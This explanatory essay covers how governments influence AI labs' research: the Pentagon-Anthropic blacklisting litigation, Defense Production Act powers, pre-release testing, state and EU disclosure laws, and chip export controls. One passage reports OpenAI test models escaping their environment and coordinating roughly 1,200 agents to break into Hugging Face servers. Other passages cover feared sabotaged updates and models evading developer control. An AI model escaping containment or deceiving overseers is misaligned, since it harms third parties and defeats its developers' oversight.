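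Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 3 September Michael replied in a post that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (quoted in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, Washington Examiner). He was right, because Lin had no authority over the section 4713 designation. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) took the post as a sign of disagreement within the administration. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was by then speaking well of the company.

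### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's basic argument is about who decides how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over some of its lawful uses.

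Michael gave examples in a four-page memo and later court declarations. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which would be a serious defect in a tool for combat. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. At the time, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic alone for AI in its classified systems. In Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model.

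The government also feared sabotage. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told Lin's court that Anthropic might go beyond objecting to the Pentagon's actions and "manipulate the software" so that it no longer worked as expected. Nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights, so a hidden change in a new version might be hard to find.

Anthropic replied that its limits came from knowing how its models fail. It did not think Claude could handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it thought surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Unlike ordinary software, Claude can be changed only by replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Amodei had told the department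 that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

The fear of a remote shutdown was poorly supported. Michael raised it in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one a week later. The government then relied on the danger of a "poisoned" update, while conceding that Claude was not inherently riskier than other AI models of its kind. The argument about a veto is much stronger, but it mainly supports buying from another company, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon could do. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem, and Lin pointed to existing rules that limit subcontracts with excluded companies.

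### The two rulings

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the officials' own words, including a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

She also found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with the company. Hegseth did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, although the law requires it. The government did not defend his ban on all business with Anthropic and conceded that he had no statutory authority for it.

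At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The main disagreement was over the word "manipulate" in section 4713. The majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling could turn a law against foreign spying into a way to force terms on suppliers. Henderson thought Congress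 was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk.

Frazier (2026) sides with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

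The wording of the two laws can explain part of the conflict between the courts, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert". It cannot explain their disagreement over free speech. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts.

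On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction even for a week. The government's appeal against her March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the government was expected to appeal against the August judgment too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

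The parties disputed contract terms, but Katsas's opinion may matter for training too. He accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" were a serious danger, and whether a model stops mid-task depends partly on how the lab trained it. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate arrangement that denies the military a function, the Pentagon could try to designate a lab for training its models to refuse military tasks, even if the contract had no such limits. The ruling did not go that far. A lab in that position could still offer a more obedient model to the military alone, or give up defence work.

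### Could the Defense Production Act make a lab retrain a model?

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which would have taken away the option of giving up defence work. Under the act, the government can require a company to fill national defence orders before its other work. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Biden's 2023 reporting rules relied on a different part of the act, which covers surveys of industry.

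Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. To use the act, the government would have to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Hegseth chose the designation, so no court has decided how much control the act gives the government over an AI lab.

According to Lin's order, Hegseth threatened at the February meeting to compel Anthropic's services "without the restrictions". Those restrictions were contract terms, so Anthropic could have complied by supplying the same Claude Gov under a different agreement, with no new work for its researchers.

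The government has a fairly good case for compelling that much, because the act applies to any company capable of filling the order and Anthropic was already supplying the product. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government might have answered that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the military, so the terms were negotiable. Commerce can also override some of the grounds for refusal.

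An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. If the Pentagon received the model without any contractual limits and it still refused to select targets, the Pentagon would need the lab to change the model's behaviour, which is post-training work. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold a Claude trained for autonomous killing, and that the act settles whose order comes first but gives the buyer no power to redesign the product. It would probably also object on free-speech grounds.

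The government's best reply is that the act defines services to include any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology. Anthropic already develops models for national security customers, so the government could describe retraining as more of the same service. There is also a loose precedent from March 2020, when Trump invoked the act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a medical company and did not fight the order in court, so the case shows little about an unwilling supplier. Anthropic has the stronger argument about retraining based on the wording of the regulations, though a court as deferential to the military as the D.C. Circuit was might disagree.

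The act also contains a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could try to use it to reserve part of a lab's data centres for military projects, leaving less compute for the lab's own experiments. Of the powers discussed here, this would come closest to controlling how a lab divides its compute. But it would still be a way to get work done for the government. To make a lab stop using its models to build better ones, officials would have to argue that halting research counts as allocating a resource.

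Compelled retraining also has practical weaknesses. The Pentagon told two courts that, after a contract dispute, it could not trust Anthropic to deliver an honest update. It would have even more reason to distrust a model that Anthropic's researchers had retrained under threat of prosecution. An order would bind the company, but the researchers could resign, and the Pentagon would then have to find others who knew how to do the work.

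The regulations also leave a gap for models that a lab never sells. A supplier can generally refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A lab that kept its most capable model for its own research could use that rule to resist handing the model over.

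## The view that existing tools stop short of research: pre-release access and disclosure rules

Governments also ask to examine models before customers receive them, and some require labs to disclose how they handle risk. Neither tool depends on a public contract or a transfer abroad, so either could cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research. The American system of pre-release access mostly doesn't cover such models, because the process begins with a planned release. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union cover somewhat more of what happens inside the lab.

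Pre-release access in the United States began with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, President Trump set out a more formal process.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

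Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a framework and a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only an advisory role.

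The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask officials whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day review runs up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. It also notes that the order sets no date by which anyone else must get the model. A lab and the government could therefore agree to limit access to those partners indefinitely. The 30-day period was a compromise, since officials had reportedly planned on 90 days before industry objected.

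The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Even without the disclaimer, the order could hardly have created such a requirement because, as Just Security notes, Trump cited no statute that would support a licensing scheme, and courts would probably have blocked it. Since the disclaimer covers developing models as well as releasing them, the order cannot be used to license the work that comes before a release, including research.

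### A framework that the public can't read

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House refused to publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official conceded that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios reported in September that officials did not let anyone photograph the final version when they presented it to companies on 4 August, so even those companies have had to rely on memory.

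Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended. According to Axios, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

The same account does not specify whose "employees" would have limited access to the model during the review. It more likely means government employees than the lab's own, because the order calls for safeguards against insiders and leaks while officials hold a company's model. If the limit applied to the lab's staff, the framework would interrupt internal research for up to a month.

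The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework's text. The group argues in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that companies subject to the framework cannot know what the government asks of them, that companies left out of it cannot know why, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

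### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic. Instead it gave around 20 companies a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked for the delay. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

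OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing, because the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but the charge also comes from the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

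The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out a licensing requirement. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also called its own limits voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI could legally have launched on 26 June as planned.

I find the critics more persuasive about releases. A request is harder to refuse when the official making it can impose export controls the same evening. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer likewise concludes that staying out of the framework carries significant risk. But it also notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials on the risks before the directive, so taking part did not protect it. In one respect the system is worse for a lab than an ordinary licence, which would come with published criteria and usually a right of appeal.

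The government was controlling who could use GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no limit on its own staff and no change to what it would train next. The company reported using more than 700,000 hours of chip time (measured in Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip) for automated attacks on the model's safeguards. This was substantial safety work, but OpenAI did not attribute it to the government's request.

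The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. This would matter more for research, because a lab might have to retrain the model to comply. There is no public evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished.

### Models that stay inside the lab

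The order lets a developer come forward while a model is still in development, so officials could in principle learn about it early. But coming forward is optional, and the government's access runs up to a planned release. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. This makes sense for testing, since testers may learn little about the product from a half-trained model. As a result, though, officials usually see a model after the lab has made most of its research decisions about it.

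A lab can use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview. If a lab never released a model and used it only to develop others, there would be no release date from which to count back 30 days. The classified test leaves another gap because it measures only hacking ability. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although such a model is unlikely because both skills depend heavily on writing software.

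An unreleased model can also do harm outside the lab. In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Protect Democracy's complaint cites an analysis by outside evaluators, which found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident in August. People familiar with the White House framework told Axios that it has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, so it would not have required OpenAI's report.

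### From reporting training runs to reporting risks

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. In September 2024, Commerce proposed collecting this information every quarter, including plans for the next six months. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

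Under that duty, officials would have learned when a lab was about to commit a large amount of compute to one model. They could not have refused permission, and the duty would not have covered the smaller experiments in which labs work out their methods. No federal rule has replaced it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which require less disclosure about training plans and more about risk.

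California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a developer's models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

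The lab must also publish a report on each new model before or when it releases it. "Release" here means making the model available to third parties, so the lab need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. But its framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively within the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The lab must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab proposes.

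This is the closest any American law now comes to covering automated AI research. A lab that hands much of its research to AI agents is using a model extensively within the company, so it needs a stated process for considering the risks first. But the law sets no standard for that process, and the state cannot reject the lab's conclusion.

The lab is legally required to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI, which had written the framework, disagreed, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30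 days.

California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would pay that much for compute about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably do more than the fines to make labs comply.

SB 53 also requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and these can involve unreleased models. But the categories are narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Probably not every break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify.

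### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher than the final law. It barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state regulate the risk a released model posed as well as the developer's process. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes as a condition of signing the act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and the ones that became law resemble what the industry already does.

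Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law still differs from California's in exempting universities doing research and in covering only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a close match to California's. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer must release the public report before deploying a new model or substantially changing an existing one. California's report has the same trigger.

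Illinois also requires independent safety audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to do so. KPMG describes these as annual audits of compliance, so an auditor would mainly check whether a large developer had followed the law and its own framework. The audit could still reveal a good deal about internal use if the framework contains specific commitments about it, but a vague framework would leave the auditor little to check.

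The European Union's AI Act has a broader scope and much larger penalties, but it too focuses on models and systems on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a company offers a model in the EU. It also generally excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

For a model that the lab does intend to sell in Europe, some duties start during development. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the European threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. It must also document its training methods, main design choices and compute use, and give the documentation to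 the Commission's AI Office on request. None of the American laws gives officials comparable information about training methods.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, labs assess risks throughout a model's development, with lighter tests at chosen points. They have to consider, among other capabilities, the model's ability to automate AI research. They send the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market, and in most cases have outside experts evaluate the model.

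Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. On paper this is the strongest limit on research in any of these rules, because it could require a lab to stop before it had a product. The lab sets the criteria for "acceptable" itself, in a framework that the AI Office can question. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic reported revenue of $14 billion a year in February 2026, 3% of which would be $420 million.

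| Law | Takes effect | Coverage of internal use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework and regular summaries to the state | Lab must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Core duties largely the same as California's | No audit requirement |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Modelled on California's | Annual independent audit |
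| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Risk assessment during development, for models meant for the EU market | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's response to the safety failures of 2026 relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

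The accord comes closer to research than Trump's June order because outside evaluators and boards can look at how a lab uses a model internally, whereas a test before release does not cover internal use. But the accord is a moral obligation, which the government cannot enforce, and its single page leaves little room to specify what an evaluator may see or what a board must do about a bad report. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord does mention possible future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start".

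David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI again, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They may be, and employees and journalists can cite a public promise if the companies break it. But OpenAI also publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, and the team did not get it, even though that promise was more specific than "four layers" of control.

### Britain and China

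Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs. It has considerable technical expertise but no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch.

China's rules are compulsory but apply only to services for the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model and use it for research without filing anything under these rules, even if the regulator would not approve it as a public chatbot.

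### What officials can see of the five decisions

Taken together, the rules give officials a fairly good view of finished models and a patchy view of the research behind them.

| Research decision | What officials can learn | What the rules limit |
|---|---|---|
| How the lab divides its compute | In the EU, that a very large training run is under way or planned | Nothing |
| Which capabilities it pursues | Test results for models nearing release, and summaries of risk assessments | Under the EU code, further development if the lab judges the risk unacceptable |
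| Which training methods it uses | In the EU, a description of the methods behind models on the market | No method as such |
| Whether new models help build the next ones | In California, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Use that breaks the lab's own framework |
| How much safety research it does | Which tests and safeguards it uses | The lab must do some risk assessment, but no rule sets an amount |

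The limits in the last column mostly depend on what a lab has promised and how it judges its own risks. Still, a lab that has written down a threshold for dangerous capabilities will find it harder to ignore a test result above that threshold, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois may ask what the lab did next. These process rules can also cover methods invented after the legislature voted.

Pre-release access and disclosure rules are weakest on the use of AI to speed up AI research. Suppose a lab gives most of its experiments to a new model that it has no plans to release. Under the June order, the lab has no release to discuss with the government. In California, it has to follow its framework, consider whether the arrangement could lead to a catastrophe, and send the state a summary of any assessment. If the lab concludes that the risk is low, it can carry on, and the state cannot make it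 wait.

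## The view that outside pressure redirects research anyway

A lab may change its research plans even when no rule requires it to. It needs chips, electricity, building permits, visas for its staff and access to foreign markets, and officials can make each of these easier or harder to get. Losing any of them could hurt the lab far more than dropping a project would. A sensible lab therefore tries to anticipate what officials would object to and avoid it. If this is right, the wording of export law or disclosure law is a poor guide to how much influence a government has.

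Anthropic's offer of compute for government research, part of its June 2026 settlement with the Commerce Department, fits this view. People who hold it expect labs to make many smaller concessions before any dispute begins.

### Soft nationalization

Nationalization usually means that the state takes ownership of a company. Under soft nationalization, the owners stay in place while the government gradually gains control over the company's decisions through many partial measures. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States and expects it to proceed in stages.

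First the government makes sure it can see what labs are doing, through reporting, testing and security requirements. Then it gains a say over who may use a model and whether certain releases go ahead. In the third stage it becomes involved in the labs' operations through classified development projects, helps allocate their computing capacity, and gives the work it favours priority access to chips and power. Seizing the labs becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis. The labs would resemble defence contractors, which are privately owned but have security-cleared staff and put the government first in an emergency.

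The article also explains why a government would prefer partial levers to taking over a lab. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, and the leading labs have ties to cloud companies, chip suppliers and millions of customers. Partial levers avoid most of those questions, and the labs have a reason to cooperate because they want government help with chips, power and permits.

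Much of the first stage and parts of the second already exist. A government would gain real control over research only in the third stage, because allocating a lab's computing capacity also means deciding which experiments can run. There is little American evidence for that stage. The article's most concrete example is that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

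The argument also depends on officials pushing labs in the same direction, but in September 2026 the Commerce Department and the Pentagon were at odds over Anthropic. A lab may have more freedom when two departments want different things from it than when it faces only one. The White House has since set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which could get the departments to agree. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the department's dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force and handles the government's relationship with the labs.

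### Changing research and steering it

A government changes a lab's research if the lab makes different decisions than it otherwise would have. The government steers the research only if those decisions move it toward a goal the government has chosen. Cutting off a lab's chips will almost certainly change its research, but the lab still picks the new direction, and may pick one the government likes even less.

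Showing that outside pressure changed a lab's research takes care, because AI labs everywhere want cheaper training and safer products. A lab that becomes more efficient after an export control may simply be doing what its competitors do.

### A model designed around a restricted chip

China provides the best evidence on scarcity, because the United States has restricted its supply of advanced chips since October 2022 and Chinese labs publish detailed technical reports. One of them, DeepSeek, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market by modifying its H100 to comply with the American rules of the time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), reports that the H800 exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

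V3 is a sparse model, or mixture of experts. Much of it consists of small networks called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Zhao and colleagues describe a setup with 256 experts spread evenly across eight servers. The model selects eight experts for each token. If those eight are all on different servers, the token has to cross the network between servers eight times. That network is slow, carrying about 40 gigabytes a second for each chip in practice, compared with about 160 for the link inside a server.

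DeepSeek therefore made the model choose all eight experts from at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster internal link passes it on to the right chips. If one crossing takes time *t*, the worst case falls from 8*t* to 4*t*. The typical saving is smaller, roughly a quarter, because eight experts picked at random would be spread over about 5.3 servers on average. The drawback is that the model sometimes can't use a suitable expert because it is on a fifth server.

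The link speeds are evidence against the idea that the American export rules led to the four-server limit. The limit reduces traffic between servers, whereas the rules had slowed the link inside them. With H100s, the internal link would have been about nine times as fast as the network, instead of four times, so keeping traffic inside a server would have helped at least as much.

Other choices in V3 depended on the restricted chip to different degrees.

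| Choice | DeepSeek's reason | Would it make sense with unrestricted chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | Much less computation per token | Yes |
| 8-bit numbers for much of training | Half the memory of 16-bit numbers | Yes |
| Experts from at most four servers | Slow network between servers | Yes |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Inefficient over the H800's slower link | Less clearly |
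| Just over 2,000 chips on a network designed for up to 16,384 | "Policy and regulatory constraints" | Probably not |

Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation among several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly, so a slower link between them directly slows the calculation. Even here, DeepSeek had another reason to avoid the technique. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls it "costly" and explains that the company saved enough memory to do without it.

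Labs with no shortage of legal chips were also doing the things described in the top rows of the table. Google researchers published work on sparse language models in 2017, and the French lab Mistral released one in 2023. Efficiency was improving across the industry too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek would very likely have built a sparse, efficient model even without the export controls. The controls had more effect on how many chips it could use to train that model.

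### When scarcity works through prices

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained a sparse model with 290 billion parameters on five kinds of chip. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant's Ling Team puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with high-end chips and 5.08 million, or 20% less, with lower-grade ones. The team says it used the weaker hardware because of cost and a persistent shortage of high-end chips.

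Those two reasons are hard to separate. The most powerful chip on the team's list costs 27.5 yuan an hour, almost four times as much as the most readily available one at 7 yuan, but on paper it is less than three times as fast. A manager who had never heard of export controls might choose the cheaper chip from those figures alone. But if the controls made powerful chips scarcer and so helped to push up their price, they still influenced the decision, even if the manager's motive was commercial.

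Using several kinds of chip also gave Ant's researchers different problems. They had to build tools for moving training from one kind to another, and found that tiny differences in precision could add up to significantly different results over a long run. A lab with enough identical chips could have used that time for other work.

### Counting papers

Jin and colleagues looked for the same effect across Chinese research. They counted AI papers on six subjects related to saving compute, including compressing models, running them faster and training them with less memory. For each quarter they subtracted the American count from the Chinese one, then compared the result with the figure for the third quarter of 2022, just before the October controls. China's count rose relative to the American one in several of these subjects.

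The result is consistent with chip controls redirecting research, but it is weak evidence that they did, because the study compares numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's output. Suppose Chinese researchers published 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency, and then doubled their output in every subject. They would publish 100 more papers on efficiency without having changed their priorities. China's AI publishing did grow sharply relative to America's.

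The timing also makes the effect of the October 2022 controls hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them, and researchers everywhere became interested in cheap ways to adapt and run language models. The count also includes universities, which rarely have many chips under any export policy. Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association.

They also measured how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese, and by only 0.012 among those classed as American. But they inferred each developer's country from the time of day, and the hours they assigned to China probably include most of the European working day. Copying a project also shows interest in using open models, which is different from a lab's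 choice of research.

Scarcity might even have made research more productive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. These are chip companies, not AI labs, though, and they may have filed more patents because they had to replace things they used to buy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for research into the possible side effects of controls, including faster algorithmic progress through "constraints breeding creativity".

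### The move to Huawei's chips

The switch to Chinese chips is better evidence of a change in research, because a lab with free access to Nvidia's products would have little commercial reason to make it. Most AI software works best on Nvidia hardware. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that a widely used program for running language models needs a separate Ascend version, which replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features.

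Labs have moved to Chinese chips in steps, starting with the easier work. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chips were succeeding at inference but struggling with training, which is far more complex. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how, by July, researchers had used a large Huawei Ascend system to post-train DeepSeek's V4 models, adjusting all of their parameters.

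DeepSeek's next step would be to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The V5 training is still only a plan, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces it to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese financial newspaper.

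DeepSeek's work now goes beyond adapting software to helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, Chu (2026) reported for the state-owned Global Times that DeepSeek also released its own software for running models on Ascend on 1 December 2026, which lets other companies skip much of the adaptation work.

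Chinese government policy is another possible cause, besides American export controls. The government made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plan of 2016, well before the chip controls. It can also influence labs through procurement, planning and the supply of computing power, which The Cairo Review calls "state steering". A Chinese lab that adopts Huawei's chips pleases its government and is also less exposed to American restrictions. The controls probably made the switch more urgent, but Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance.

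The results are mixed for Washington. It meant the controls to slow China's progress by limiting access to compute, and DeepSeek did train V3 on an eighth of the chips that its network design could have connected. Adapting to Huawei's chips also takes time that Chinese labs could have spent improving their models. But a lab that can train on domestic chips will be much less vulnerable to the next American restriction.

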